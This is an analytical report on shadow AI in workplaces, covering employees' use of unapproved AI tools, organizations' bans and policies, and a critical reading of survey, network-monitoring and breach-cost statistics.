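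BlackFog's most quoted finding is that 77% of the organizations with an exposure said it involved an AI tool the company had approved. That is about 145 of the 400. This doesn't show that approved tools are more dangerous than unapproved ones, because employees may use them more, and a company can see far more of what happens in accounts it administers than in private ones. The figure also combines different recipients, so a confidential file that an assistant showed to the wrong colleague might count the same as one that reached a stranger. The finding does support the modest point that approving a tool determines which vendor gets the data but doesn't stop staff from entering things the employer never meant to send there.

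Organizations protect some kinds of data less than others. For design, creative and marketing material, 32% of respondents could watch staff share it but not reliably prevent it, and another 20% relied mainly on policies or training. About half could technically prevent risky sharing of sales data, source code and other intellectual property.

A written rule can also fail because nobody can follow it. For *Between Policy and Practice* (2026), Neumann, Bischof and colleagues interviewed 17 people at three German organizations between March and May 2025 and read the organizations' internal guidelines. One company, called GMT in the paper, has around 150 employees and builds software for other businesses. Its guideline allows staff to use AI-generated content only after two independent, authorized people have reviewed it and approved it by email. A developer who asked an assistant for ten code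 snippets in a morning would need twenty approvals, and the researchers concluded that the rule was unworkable.

GMT's guideline also requires at least two training sessions a year on AI and the law. Some interviewees had never heard of the sessions, and others said the training only explained the guideline. GMT's staff used ChatGPT more than any other AI tool, although GMT had not licensed it.

### Tacit permission

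Another of the three German organizations, given the pseudonym Dinoco, is one of the world's largest carmakers. Neumann and colleagues studied a software site at the company with about 450 employees. Dinoco's compliance department had not approved ChatGPT, but the developers had an informal agreement that they could use it in their "private time". Several interviewees used the paid Pro version for work tasks.

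Calling ChatGPT use private time makes the employee look responsible for the prompt instead of the company. But if a developer pastes in a piece of unreleased cockpit software during a lunch break, OpenAI receives the same text, on the same terms for individuals, as it would have an hour later. DHS's exception was at least supposed to be short and limited, whereas nobody at Dinoco seems to have specified what kinds of work employees could put into ChatGPT during private time. The evidence is thin, however, because it comes from four interviews of about half an hour each at a single site.

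The third organization, an eight-employee consulting firm called Insight Inc., pays for ChatGPT but has no formal structure for governing its use. Staff told Neumann and colleagues that they sometimes use private accounts for sensitive topics to keep the data separate. This is understandable, since they work inside their clients' teams, some of them at banks. But it moves the most delicate material into accounts that the firm can't see, administer or close.

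Tacit permission is hard to measure because it is undocumented. BlackFog (2026) surveyed 1,000 workers in the UK and 1,000 in the US in November 2025, and 21% thought their employer would "turn a blind eye" to unapproved AI tools if the work was done on time, IT Brief New Zealand reported. Some of them are probably wrong about their employer, but others may have seen their manager ignore the use of unapproved tools.

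Managers' own accounts are better evidence that they know about unapproved AI use. For *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (2026), Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues interviewed 32 executives and leaders in security, governance and technology between December 2025 and April 2026. The interviewees worked at 27 Australian operators of communications, energy and water services, which are strictly regulated. At every operator but one, they described unapproved AI use as common. One said that anyone who denied having it "is probably dreaming", and another admitted to having used an unapproved tool to prepare a technical report. Some also said that administrators with elevated access to company systems were using AI informally. A few described workplaces that allow experimentation within broad limits, which comes close to permission. For the others, it is difficult to tell whether managers accepted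 the practice or only knew about it.

### Approval inherited from existing software

Companies usually review a supplier when they first take it on, so a feature the supplier adds later may never be reviewed. Suppose the manufacturer's contract-editing service adds a button that summarizes a draft. The service might produce the summary by sending the text to a language model run by another company, which the original review did not cover. The manufacturer has signed nothing new, and the salesperson would be following the rules if she clicked the button, because it is part of a tool she is supposed to use.

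Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues call this "unassessed capability expansion" and count it among the three main ways shadow AI weakens security at the Australian operators. The other two are data leaving through channels the company doesn't control and the loss of records about who did what. They found no major incident from any of the three, so these organizations have not yet measured the risk from embedded features.

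Dinoco's license for Microsoft Copilot is a milder and better-documented case, because people did make a decision. According to Neumann and colleagues, the compliance department and top management chose AI tools cautiously, preferred established vendors, and licensed Copilot through the company's existing Office 365 agreements. ChatGPT, which had no such agreement, stayed unapproved.

An approval inherited from an existing vendor agreement can provide real protection. Dinoco already had a contract it could hold the vendor to, and one developer said that an agreement barred the use of Dinoco's data to train or evaluate the model. But an agreement about e-mail and documents covers how they are stored. It doesn't address what an assistant connected to them can find, or to whom it can show what it finds.

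GMT used a slower process. It keeps a list of approved tools, sorts them by the risk categories in the EU's AI Act, requires management approval, and has an internal expert group check each newly requested tool for risks such as data leakage and the transmission of usage data. At the time of the interviews, GMT had licensed GitHub Copilot, which suggests code, and Microsoft Copilot, but not ChatGPT. Dinoco's list was the same. With two companies this could be coincidence, but it is a reason not to assume that a shortcut lets in tools a full review would have rejected.

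### Bans that employers later narrowed

Many organizations banned chat assistants when they were new. *The Shadow AI Catch-22*, by DNV, a consultancy that advises companies on such risks, gives a second-hand figure of roughly one in four organizations that first responded with a ban. In a memo of September 29, 2023, the US Space Force stopped its members from putting any government data into web-based generative AI tools. TechYes' *The US Space Force is the latest organization to stop employees* (2023) listed Apple and the House of Representatives among the many others with restrictions. Samsung imposed a ban in 2023 after employees uploaded source code to a chatbot, but later lifted it.

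Few organizations announce the end of a ban as clearly as its start. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How is Generative AI Reshaping Workplace Compliance* argues that "blanket bans have proved difficult to sustain". It notes that JPMorgan Chase and other banks limited staff use of AI tools, and that Goldman Sachs now gives such tools to developers. These examples make a shift across banking plausible, but they are weak evidence that any one bank reversed its policy, because Goldman's current use of AI tools does not show whether it ever banned them.

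The chief information officer for the US Senate's Sergeant-at-Arms, whose office runs much of the Senate's administration, issued a memo approving Gemini, ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot for official use, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic's Claude models are no longer available*.

An organization can narrow a ban by product, by data, or both. The Senate memo permits specific products, while DHS's 2023 policy allowed several assistants but only with public information. A product list is easier to enforce, since a network can block every other AI website, but it doesn't determine what employees may enter into the approved tools. A data limit does, but it depends on each employee judging every prompt correctly, many times a day. DHS dropped its data limit in May 2025 after suspecting that staff had ignored it. The replacement policy allowed only approved tools and listed the categories of sensitive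 data that each could accept.

### Whether AI gets more lenient treatment than other software

These cases don't by themselves show that organizations are more lenient with AI than with other software. That would require evidence that the same organizations control their other software better. BlackFog's survey results include the 35% with an unenforced rule on AI, but no matching figure for, say, free websites that convert PDFs to Word files. Those sites receive confidential contracts too, and it would be surprising if 98% of large companies had a written policy about them.

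Many organizations have been stricter with AI than with other software. The Space Force's pause covered all government data, which would include data that was already public. DHS blocked ChatGPT by default and made Coast Guard members cancel subscriptions. GMT requires two approvals for code from an assistant, which few software companies would require for a snippet a developer found on a web forum. One of the 27 Australian operators blocked every unapproved AI tool early on. Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues describe formal adoption across the sector as cautious and tightly controlled, though they found informal use almost everywhere else they looked.

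So organizations that are lenient are mostly lenient in practice and seldom in their rules. Strict rules and lenient practice may even reinforce each other. Neumann and colleagues argue that people bypass strict policies that ignore how they work, and that a ban without a practical alternative pushes use into informal arrangements, as at Dinoco. Their three cases fit this explanation but are too few to rule out others. Staff at Insight Inc. also used private accounts, even though the company had hardly any rules.

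Perhaps none of this is particular to AI. Canale and Soulis treat generative AI as the fastest wave of shadow IT so far. The advice from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has also barely changed. In the agency's *Spotlight on shadow IT* (July 2023), Simon B wrote that technical controls are only part of the solution and that organizations should find out which needs their staff are trying to meet. ITPro reports that the agency's 2026 guidance on shadow AI advises organizations not to assume they can eliminate the practice, and again to learn why people do it.

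CISA also had a leak that did not involve AI, the one that prompted Grassley's letter in June 2026. A contractor's employee had reportedly kept passwords and keys to CISA's cloud accounts in a public folder named "Private-CISA" on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Security researchers alerted the agency, and the folder went offline soon afterwards, but some of the keys reportedly worked for another 48 hours. CISA said it had no indication of compromised data. This seems the worse lapse of the two, since anyone on the internet could have opened the folder, while only OpenAI is known to have received the contracting documents. CISA had blocked ChatGPT for nearly everyone at the agency, but it was still exposed through a contractor's use of an ordinary developer website.

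The speed of AI adoption does seem to be different, and it affects how organizations loosen their rules. The National Cyber Security Centre expects shadow AI to persist because employees take up new services faster than organizations can assess them and offer alternatives, according to Infosecurity Magazine. In BlackFog's survey, 39% of security decision-makers said that AI adoption was outpacing their ability to govern it, and only 27% of that group had comprehensive controls. If BlackFog measured controls the same way throughout, about 75% of the other respondents would have them. The direction of cause is unclear, because weak controls could also make a security team feel outpaced.

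A second difference is in what the tools do. Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues point out that general-purpose AI systems handle many kinds of task and can give different answers to the same request, which fits badly with rules written for software that has a known purpose and predictable behavior. A reviewer can list in advance what a payroll service will receive, but not what a few thousand employees will paste into a chat assistant, so even a careful review of the assistant approves something vaguer. It is still unclear whether this leads companies to accept more risk from AI than from their other suppliers. Finding out would require asking the same companies the same questions about both.

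## How many employees use unapproved AI tools and what they put into them

Estimates of how many employees use unapproved AI tools range from 31% to 93%, depending on who was surveyed and what was counted. Other figures cover how many people enter confidential data, how often security software stops them, and how many companies suffer a breach involving such tools. None of these numbers converts easily into another. A salesperson who pastes a draft contract into a personal AI account appears in survey results if she admits it, in security software's records only if one of its rules recognizes the contract, and in a breach study only if an attacker later gets hold of the contract.

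### Use of unapproved tools

The largest of the employee surveys, and the only one led by a university, is *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025). It covered 48,340 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and mid-January 2025, of whom 32,352 were working. KPMG, a consultancy, and the University of Melbourne paid for the study, and the university's researchers ran it independently. Among employees who use AI at work, 44% said they had used it in ways that broke their employer's policies or guidelines, 13% "rarely" and 31% at least sometimes.

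The 44% excludes employees who don't use AI, so the share of the whole workforce must be smaller. In the same survey, 58% of employees used AI at work regularly. If only those regular users answered the question, the 44% would amount to about a quarter of all employees. Occasional users probably answered too, which would put the true share between a quarter and 44%. The survey also sampled about 1,000 people in each country, whether small like Latvia or large like India, so the global average may not describe any particular country well.

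Employees may also break policy while using an approved tool, for example by entering customer records into the company's own assistant. The survey's other well-known figure, that 61% had avoided revealing their use of AI, doesn't isolate the use of unapproved tools either, because it can include people who presented a draft from an approved assistant as their own work.

Company-sponsored surveys tend to ask about unapproved tools or accounts more directly, and they report higher figures. Microsoft's *Rise in ‘Shadow AI’ tools raising security concerns for UK organisations* reports 71%, and PagerDuty's *66% of Office Professionals Have Used AI Tools or Services at Work* (2026) reports 66%. TELUS Digital (2025) found that 68% used personal accounts.

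| Survey | Date | Who answered | What they reported | What the sponsor sells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gillespie and colleagues | November 2024 to January 2025 | Employees in 47 countries who use AI at work | 44% had used AI in ways that contravene policy | Consulting (KPMG) |
| TELUS Digital | January 2025 | 1,000 US staff of companies with at least 5,000 employees, all of whom had used an AI assistant at work | 68% used public assistants through personal accounts | An AI platform for employers |
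| Microsoft | October 2025 | 2,003 UK employees | 71% had used unapproved consumer AI tools at work | Copilot |
| PagerDuty | April 2026 | Office staff outside IT, at companies with revenue of at least $500 million in four countries, who had used AI for work | 66% had used AI tools they believed company policy did not allow | Software for IT operations, including AI agents |

Two of the sponsors' announcements describe a broader group than their percentages cover. PagerDuty's title refers to "office professionals", but the 66% is a share of those who had ever used AI for work. TELUS Digital's summary gives the 68% as a share of "enterprise employees", although everyone in the sample had already used an assistant. Neither percentage applies to a company's whole staff.

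TELUS Digital asked about accounts, not approval, so some of its 68% may not have broken any rules. For example, Rowe's *Risks of ‘Shadow AI’* reports that in the BlackFog survey of 2,000 workers, 34% used free versions of tools their company had approved.

Microsoft's 71% is harder to explain because it is a share of employees in general, including people in shops, schools and hospitals. Gillespie and colleagues' survey, about ten months earlier, found that only 49% of employees in advanced economies regularly used any AI at work. The figures could both be right, since Microsoft counted anyone who had ever used an unapproved tool and AI use probably grew during 2025. Alternatively, Microsoft's sample may have overrepresented office workers or AI enthusiasts. Microsoft also reports that 51% use such tools every week, but it is unclear whether that means 51% of all respondents or 51% of the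 71%, which would be 36% of all respondents.

Another PagerDuty result is a reason for caution about the survey. Of those who had used a tool they thought was forbidden, 48% said they had faced formal consequences such as a warning or disciplinary action. That would be nearly a third of all AI-using office staff at these companies (48% of 66%), and it seems unlikely that large employers have disciplined so many people over AI. Some respondents may have counted a general reminder about the rules as a warning, and others may have clicked through the online questionnaire without much thought. Either problem could distort the 66% as well. PagerDuty's margin of error of 2.8 percentage points covers only chance variation in who was sampled.

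Two US surveys give slightly lower figures, both about 60%. Journal of Accountancy's *Lurking in the shadows* describes a survey by Cybernews, a security news site, which found that 59% of more than 1,000 employees used AI tools their companies had not formally approved. IBM's *Is rising AI adoption across the US workforce creating shadow AI risks?* reports that 80% of American office workers use AI in their jobs and only 22% rely exclusively on tools their employer provides, which leaves about 60% who use at least one other tool. The two figures may agree partly by chance, because an employer can approve a tool without providing it.

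Senior people report more unapproved use than their staff. In the Cybernews survey, 93% of executives and senior managers said they used unapproved tools. *UK senior leaders more likely to use Shadow AI tools* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports a smaller difference from a survey of 2,000 UK and US employees published by TrustedTech. In that survey, 62% of UK senior leaders used unapproved tools, against 31% of employees below decision-maker level. Senior leaders are a minority in such samples, so their percentages are based on fewer answers. But the pattern matters because executives can usually open more confidential documents than junior employees.

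All these surveys depend on employees knowing what their employer allows, but in the Melbourne study, 56% had used AI tools at work without knowing whether it was allowed. Some people therefore report violations that never happened, and others overlook real ones. The researchers think their own figures may be too low, because people tend to hide behavior that makes them look bad, even in an anonymous survey. Sponsorship could inflate the figures, since every company in the table except KPMG sells something it presents as the safer alternative. The university-led survey produced the lowest number, but it also asked the broadest question in the most countries, so the difference can't be attributed to sponsorship.

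### What executives believe

Surveys of executives show whether they believe unapproved use happens anywhere in their company, not how many employees do it. In September 2026 the automation company Turbotic surveyed more than 1,000 senior decision-makers involved in AI projects at UK businesses. According to Decision Marketing's *Shadow AI ‘out of control’ in marketing departments*, 88% believed that staff in their organization used AI without approval, and 51% feared that employees were feeding confidential data into it. One employee is enough to make the first belief true, and a company of 5,000 people would have 50 such employees even if only 1% used an unapproved tool.

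Five months earlier, the design studio Studio Graphene had commissioned a poll of 500 managers, directors and executives at UK businesses. Only 48% knew or suspected that employees used unapproved AI tools, according to Workplace Insight's *Use of unauthorised AI sparks security and compliance concerns for businesses* (2026). Growth in AI use can hardly explain a 40-point gap in five months. Turbotic's respondents all worked on AI, which would make them more likely to notice unapproved use. But 27% of them had never heard the term "shadow AI" before the survey, so they presumably learned what it meant and judged their own company within a few minutes.

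Many estimates of unapproved AI use are guesswork. Think Digital Partners' *Two thirds of UK firms lack visibility over what staff share* (2026) reports on a January 2026 survey of 333 IT decision-makers at UK organizations with at least 7,500 employees. The survey was sponsored by SailPoint, which sells software for controlling access to company data. If most IT departments can't see what staff share with AI tools, the directors they report to can't know either. Their guesses may well be low. Canale and Soulis cite a review of 107 studies of older shadow IT, which concluded that chief information officers vastly underestimate its extent.

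### Confidential data entered

Survey results on what people put into AI tools vary even more, because "confidential" has no agreed meaning. In TELUS Digital's survey of 1,000 AI assistant users, 57% had entered sensitive information into a public assistant. In PagerDuty's survey, 88% of office professionals had shared work-related information of any kind with a public AI tool outside their company's internal systems. Both surveys list what people entered.

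| Type of information | TELUS Digital, January 2025 | PagerDuty, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any of the types listed | 57% | 88% |
| E-mails and other correspondence | Not listed | 43% |
| Meeting notes or summaries | Not listed | 40% |
| Personal data such as names and e-mail addresses | 31% | Not listed |
| Product or project details | 29% | Not listed |
| Customer information | 21% | 34% |
| Financial information | 11% (confidential only) | 31% |
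| Confidential company documents or strategies | Not listed | 31% |
| Code or technical specifications | Not listed | 23% |

The 88% figure is nearly useless as a measure of risk because work-related information includes harmless material such as an e-mail about the office party. TELUS Digital's largest category has a similar problem, because a request to polish a message to a colleague would normally include the colleague's name. The lower rows are more informative. Between the TELUS Digital and PagerDuty surveys, the share for customer information rose from 21% to 34% and the share for financial information from 11% to 31%. The financial figures aren't directly comparable, though, because TELUS Digital asked only about confidential financial information and PagerDuty asked about any kind.

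Several surveys, including PagerDuty's, find that about a third of employees have entered data their employer would clearly want to protect into AI tools. Writer, which sells AI software to businesses, surveyed 2,400 executives and employees of large enterprises. One in three employees said they had entered proprietary, confidential or sensitive company information into such tools, according to SecurityBrief UK. In Gillespie and colleagues' study, 48% of employees who use AI had uploaded company information, such as financial, sales or customer data, to a public AI tool (34% at least sometimes and 14% rarely). About a third therefore seems a fair estimate for office staff who use AI, although the surveys don't measure quite the same thing.

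None of these figures measures how much data employees share. An employee who pasted one price list into ChatGPT in 2023 counts the same as one who pastes a price list every morning. If a small group of heavy users accounts for most of the confidential text, as is common with other kinds of software use, a company could halve its exposure without changing the survey result much.

KPMG provides better evidence of a trend because it asked Canadians the same questions in 2023 and 2024. Its *Gen AI surges in workplaces posing risks to employers* (2024) reports that 24% of generative AI users had entered proprietary company data, such as human resources or supply chain information, into public tools, up from 16% in 2023. The share who had entered private company financial data rose from 12% to 19%. Since more Canadians were using these tools by 2024, the number of people entering confidential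 data grew faster than the percentages. The comparison ends in 2024, before many employers had bought enterprise accounts.

Gillespie and colleagues also found that policy-breaking and uploads of sensitive information were most common, at 67%, among employees who said their organization had banned generative AI. The rate was 56% where a policy guided its use, 38% among those unsure whether a policy existed, and 33% where there was no policy. The researchers suggest that outright bans may be ineffective.

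The figures show that many people keep using AI after a ban, but not how many would have used it without one, so they don't establish that bans cause uploads. Employees can't violate a policy that doesn't exist, which lowers the rate among employees without a policy almost by definition. People who use AI heavily are also more likely to have looked up the rules, and some employers probably introduced a ban because staff had already uploaded something they shouldn't have.

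### Policy violations that software detected

Network records avoid the problem of people misreporting what they do. The best-known source is the security company Zscaler, which routes its customers' internet traffic through its own cloud and inspects it. Zscaler's *ThreatLabz 2026 AI Security Report* (2026) counted 989.3 billion requests to AI tools from about 9,000 organizations during 2025. Customers' policies blocked 39% of these requests.

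The report also counted 410,181,006 violations of DLP rules involving ChatGPT, which Zscaler said was a 99.3% increase. *Sensitive Enterprise Data Uploads to AI Models Double in a Year* (Palmer, 2026) was among the news articles that repeated the number. A doubling of violations would suggest that staff had become less careful if traffic had stayed the same, but only that they were using AI more if traffic had also doubled.

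In Zscaler (2026), violations in ChatGPT rose by 99.3% while ChatGPT's traffic grew by just 6%, so violations per transaction nearly doubled (1.993 / 1.06 ≈ 1.9). Comparing ChatGPT violations with traffic to every AI tool, which grew by 83%, would give a rise of only about 9% (1.993 / 1.83 ≈ 1.09). Zscaler first put the growth in AI traffic at 91% and corrected it to 83% in February 2026, according to a notice on the report.

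The 99.3% figure is almost certainly wrong. Zscaler's *ThreatLabz 2025 AI Security Report* (2025) contains the earlier counts for comparison with the new ones.

| ChatGPT traffic through Zscaler | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transactions | 113.9 billion (February to December) | 120.2 billion (full year) | Up 6% |
| Data transferred | 1,481 terabytes | 2,021 terabytes | Up 36% |
| DLP violations | 2,915,502 | 410,181,006 (June to December only) | 141 times as many |

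A rise from 2.9 million to 410 million is an increase of about 14,000%. Dividing the increase by the new total instead of the old one gives 99.3%. The same mistake would explain the report's other growth figure for violations, in which Zscaler gives a rise from 41,041 to 242 million in Codeium, a coding assistant, as an increase of 100%. The low starting point of 2.9 million does not look like a misprint, because Claremont Graduate University's *New Release* (2025) cites a separate Zscaler report that found 4.2 million violations across all AI applications in 2024.

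Zscaler's corrected figures show about 26 ChatGPT violations per million transactions in 2024 and at least 3,400 in 2025, even if seven months of violations are spread over a full year of traffic. An increase of more than 130 times in one year is too large to be explained by employees becoming more careless. Data per transaction rose by 29%, so longer prompts and bigger files might explain a small part of the increase.

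Most of the increase must come from a change in what Zscaler counted. More customers may have switched on DLP for AI tools, or Zscaler may have added rules or started counting each match separately. The lists of the most common violations also suggest a change in counting. Japanese company numbers, British health service numbers and Australian Medicare numbers were all in the top ten for 2025, but none of them were the year before. Growth also varied widely between tools. Violations in Codeium rose about 5,900-fold while its traffic rose 17-fold, and violations in Microsoft Copilot rose sevenfold while its traffic fell. Zscaler's data therefore can't show whether staff became less careful. Heavier use of ChatGPT isn't the explanation either, because its traffic was nearly flat.

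Zscaler defines a violation as an attempt to send sensitive data that a policy blocked, so its total of 410 million leaves out any leaks that the rules missed. One person who retries a blocked prompt three times may be counted several times. A coding assistant can send pieces of a file automatically as a developer types, so a single project might generate thousands of violations without anyone deciding to share it.

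Some violations have little to do with company secrets. In 2024 the ten most common types included adult content and content about self-harm and cyberbullying. In 2025 the most common type was "name leakage". Palmer's headline wrongly describes all 18,033 terabytes sent to AI tools as sensitive. That figure covers every kind of data, including text sent to Grammarly for spelling correction.

Violations per person can't be calculated from Zscaler's data because the company does not publish how many employees its customers have or how many of those customers run data loss prevention (DLP) on AI traffic. The data also doesn't separate unapproved tools from approved ones, which Zscaler says account for most of the AI activity it records.

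Network records miss some activity. Half of PagerDuty's respondents had used personal devices to complete work with AI. Canale and Soulis explain that network equipment may also register an AI agent's encrypted connection without identifying the program that opened it, and registers nothing when the model runs on the laptop itself. They cite a security vendor's scan of nearly 10,000 developer environments, in which 50.8% of developers had installed at least one MCP server, a program that gives an AI agent tools to work with. The vendor found some of these servers outside the companies' central inventories.

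### Breaches recorded

IBM sponsors a yearly study of data breaches by the Ponemon Institute, a research firm. Canale and Soulis summarize the 2025 edition's findings on shadow AI, the use of AI tools without approval. All the organizations in the study had been breached, and one in five said shadow AI had played a part in a breach. Where staff used a lot of it, the average breach cost $670,000 more. Only 37% of the organizations had policies for managing AI or detecting unapproved use.

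The one-in-five figure is a share of organizations that had already suffered a breach, not the chance that a company using unapproved tools will have one. Estimating that chance would require knowing how many companies with shadow AI had no breach, and IBM studies only breached organizations. This also makes the 37% figure hard to interpret, because companies without a breach may be no better at writing policies.

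The $670,000 often cited as the cost of shadow AI is a difference between two groups of companies, which may also differ in other ways that affect cost. Suppose 100 large and 100 small companies are breached, and each breach costs $6 million at a large company and $4 million at a small one, whatever AI tools their staff use. Large companies have more employees and therefore more unapproved tools, so suppose 67 of the large companies and 33 of the small ones have a high level of shadow AI. The average breach then costs $5.34 million in the high group and $4.66 million in the low group, a difference of $680,000 that is due entirely to company size.

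These numbers are invented, but the pattern is realistic. PagerDuty found more unauthorized use at companies with at least 1,500 employees (72%) than at smaller ones (60%). Industry could have the same effect. Financial companies generate the largest share of Zscaler's AI traffic, and their breaches cost an average of $6.3 million in IBM's 2026 study, compared with $4.99 million overall. Causation could also run in the other direction, because an expensive breach leads to a longer investigation, which gives investigators more time to find unapproved tools.

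Shadow AI may still add to the cost of a breach, because a company that doesn't know where its data went will probably take longer to figure out whom to notify. A fair estimate would compare companies of similar size in the same industry and country, and measure their shadow AI use before the breach. Even then, companies that tolerate unapproved tools may also be lax about passwords and software updates, which could explain part of the difference in cost.

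For the 2026 edition, Ponemon studied breaches at 602 organizations between March 2025 and February 2026. More than 20% had suffered a breach targeting AI models or applications (IBM, 2026). This figure and the previous year's one in five don't show a stable trend, because the 2025 figure concerns tools that staff used without approval, while the 2026 figure concerns attacks on AI systems, which the company may have bought or built itself.

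Executives believe such incidents are far more common. In Writer's survey, two-thirds of C-suite leaders thought their organization had already suffered a data leak or security breach because an employee used an unapproved AI tool. Writer's question covered leaks as well as breaches, and a contract that reaches only the AI vendor is a leak but not a breach. Writer also asked executives what they believed, which many of them have no way to check, whereas IBM's respondents had an incident to investigate. In IBM's 2026 study, respondents most often traced breaches of AI systems to weaknesses in the surrounding technology, with compromised APIs, applications or plug-ins accounting for 27% and badly configured cloud services for another 27%.

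## Why employees paste confidential data anyway

About a third of office staff who use AI have entered data that their employer would clearly want to protect. One common explanation is that people have too much to do and an assistant saves time. Another is that they don't know where the text goes or how likely it is to cause harm. The difference matters to employers because training can correct mistaken beliefs about risk but can't extend deadlines. The evidence for the first explanation is fairly good, though much of it concerns convenience and habit more than pressure. Many people don't know how AI tools handle their data, but there is little evidence that this causes the pasting.

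Both explanations leave out that the salesperson who pastes a contract saves herself some time, while her employer bears nearly all of the loss if the contract gets out.

### Deadlines, convenience and habit

In BlackFog's survey of 2,000 UK and US workers, 60% agreed that unapproved AI tools were worth the security risk if they helped people work faster or meet deadlines. 63% thought it acceptable to use AI without IT oversight when the company offered no approved option. Some people who hold these views don't act on them, since only 49% of the sample said they used unapproved tools.

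Fear of losing their jobs can drive employees to break a ban on generative AI. *"Game Changer" or "Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance"?* (2025) reports interviews with blind and low-vision software professionals, who have more at stake than most because they can need many extra steps for tasks that sighted colleagues do at a glance. Some of those whose companies banned generative AI admitted to using it in secret. One described the choice as using it "behind the scenes" and keeping the job, or obeying the ban and being slower. Three participants used it on a personal laptop to avoid company devices. The interviews don't show how often fear for a job leads office staff in general to break a ban.

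Employees often use unapproved AI tools for convenience or out of habit. The cybersecurity company UpGuard (2025) surveyed 1,020 employees in the US and UK for a report that also covers workers in other countries. *Shadow AI: Execs breaking the rules* (Wright, 2025) reports that the most common reason workers gave UpGuard for using unapproved tools was that they were easier, ahead of the speed or quality of the answers. In Microsoft's UK survey, 41% of respondents said they used consumer assistants at work because they were used to them at home, and 28% said their company didn't provide one.

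Katie Smith worked in data analytics and finance at a multinational retail chain that blocked every generative AI website. She used a personal ChatGPT account to help write work e-mails, and the AI features of the design service Canva for presentations, according to SiliconANGLE's *Shadow AI: Companies struggle to control unsanctioned use of new tools* (2025). These are routine tasks, and Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues likewise describe the uses reported in industry surveys as mostly drafting, summarizing, coding and analysis.

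Usage records also fit the habit explanation. *Employees Are Misusing AI tools at Work* (Paterson, 2026) describes an analysis by Harmonic Security, the company Paterson runs, of nearly 2 million minutes of AI use at work. People brought largely the same tasks to whichever assistant they had open, their employer's or their own, and 64% of their use of personal tools at work was for business. If people used personal accounts mainly in emergencies, the tasks there should differ from those they bring to their employer's tools.

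Some employees have an approved tool but find it inadequate. In the Cybernews survey described by the Journal of Accountancy, 52% of employees said their employer provided approved AI tools, but only 33% said those tools fully met their needs.

### The compliance budget

Security researchers had an account of this behavior long before chat assistants existed. For *The Compliance Budget*, Beautement, Sasse and Wonham (2008) interviewed 17 employees of two large commercial organizations about why they did or didn't follow security policies. The employees weighed the drawbacks and benefits they saw in complying, both for themselves and for the organization. The researchers concluded that each person has limited effort to put into security, and that managers should treat that effort like any other budget. Staff comply until the effort outweighs the benefit to them, then look for ways around the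 rules.

*Designing for the Human Element in Security*, Sasse's slides on the same research, adds two points that matter for AI tools. The burden an employee perceives matters more than the measured burden, and it accumulates across all of a person's security tasks. In one example, an employee spends 30 minutes a day logging in and two hours a month updating passwords. Sasse's list of workarounds includes copying and e-mailing access-controlled documents, which is close to what the salesperson does with her contract.

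Suppose an employee has already changed an expired password that day, logged in again twice and asked IT to unblock a customer's attachment. The AI rule now asks her to rewrite a late-delivery clause herself or wait for a lawyer, when pasting it into an AI tool would take seconds. Whoever wrote the rule probably thought it would take almost no effort, but for her it comes on top of the day's other security demands. At the German software company GMT, the rule requiring two approvals for AI-generated content would use up most people's willingness to follow security rules by midday.

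If the theory is right, whether people paste depends partly on rules that have nothing to do with AI, and an employer might reduce pasting by dropping a pointless password rule, but seventeen interviews can't establish that. *"Comply or Die" Is Dead* (Kirlappos, Beautement and Sasse, 2013), a larger follow-up involving two of the same researchers, analyzed interviews with 126 employees about why they didn't comply and identified a perceived conflict between security and productive work. Both studies rely on people's own explanations, which may leave out less flattering reasons.

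### What employees know about their data

*Chat First, Worry Later* (Nirschl, Glas and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed test of whether people who use an AI assistant at work misjudge the risk. Its survey covered 224 people in Europe who used ChatGPT for their jobs. A third worked in IT, and 174 were under 35. The paper appeared in August 2026, but its remarks about OpenAI's newly launched business plans date the survey to around January 2024.

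Participants answered "true", "false" or "unsure" to eleven statements about how ChatGPT handles data, which the researchers took from OpenAI's published policies. The average score was 36%, with "unsure" counted as wrong. Guessing true or false at random would be expected to score 50%. According to the researchers, 90% wrongly believed that the privacy policy guarantees anonymization of personal information, which it mentions only as a possibility. If that figure also counts "unsure" answers as wrong, fewer people actually held the belief.

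Some of the statements test knowledge of OpenAI's policy more than knowledge of the risk. For example, 84% misjudged the statement that OpenAI claims to ensure the security of online communication channels. Someone can get this wrong and still correctly believe that the connection to ChatGPT is encrypted. So the low score shows that few users know the policy, but it overstates how wrong they are about the risk.

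The researchers also asked six questions about general privacy concerns and averaged the answers on a scale from 1 to 5, where 5 is the most concerned. They compared the 103 participants whose employer had a policy on generative AI with the 121 who reported no policy or didn't know of one. The last two rows of the table give correlations, which run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relationship.

| Measure | No policy (121 people) | Policy (103 people) |
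|---|---|---|
| Statements about data handling marked correctly | 34% | 39% |
| Privacy concern (1 to 5) | 3.83 | 3.93 |
| How often they used ChatGPT for work (1 to 4) | 2.52 | 2.46 |
| Number of different uses | 2.66 | 3.31 |
| Correlation of concern with frequency of use | −0.23 | −0.01 |
| Correlation of concern with number of uses | −0.26 | −0.09 |

People with a workplace policy knew slightly more, by about half a statement out of eleven. They were hardly more concerned, and they used ChatGPT just as often but for more purposes. Among people without a policy, those who worried more used ChatGPT less and for fewer things, but among people with one, worry made no detectable difference. Nirschl and colleagues interpret this as employees relying on their own judgment until the organization gives them guidance. Another possibility is that a policy reassures people, so they stop asking whether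 a particular paste is safe.

The evidence for either reading is weak. The study tested the two groups separately, and a relationship can be significant in one group but not the other even when it is equally strong in both. A standard test of the published correlations gives a probability of about one in ten that chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one for frequency, and about one in five for number of uses. Nirschl and colleagues also point out that organizations with a policy may already have been more aware of privacy risks.

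The study measured how often and how widely people used ChatGPT, not whether they had pasted confidential data into it. Usage is an imperfect guide to risk, because a developer who asks a hundred questions about public software risks less than a salesperson who pastes in one contract. The study's questions about concern also dealt with participants' own personal information, which people may guard differently from their employer's. In *Generative AI in Saudi Arabia* (2026), a national survey, employees put their chance of sharing their date of birth with an AI tool at about 0.18, compared with 0.37 among unemployed people. Employees who protect their own details may still paste in a customer's prices.

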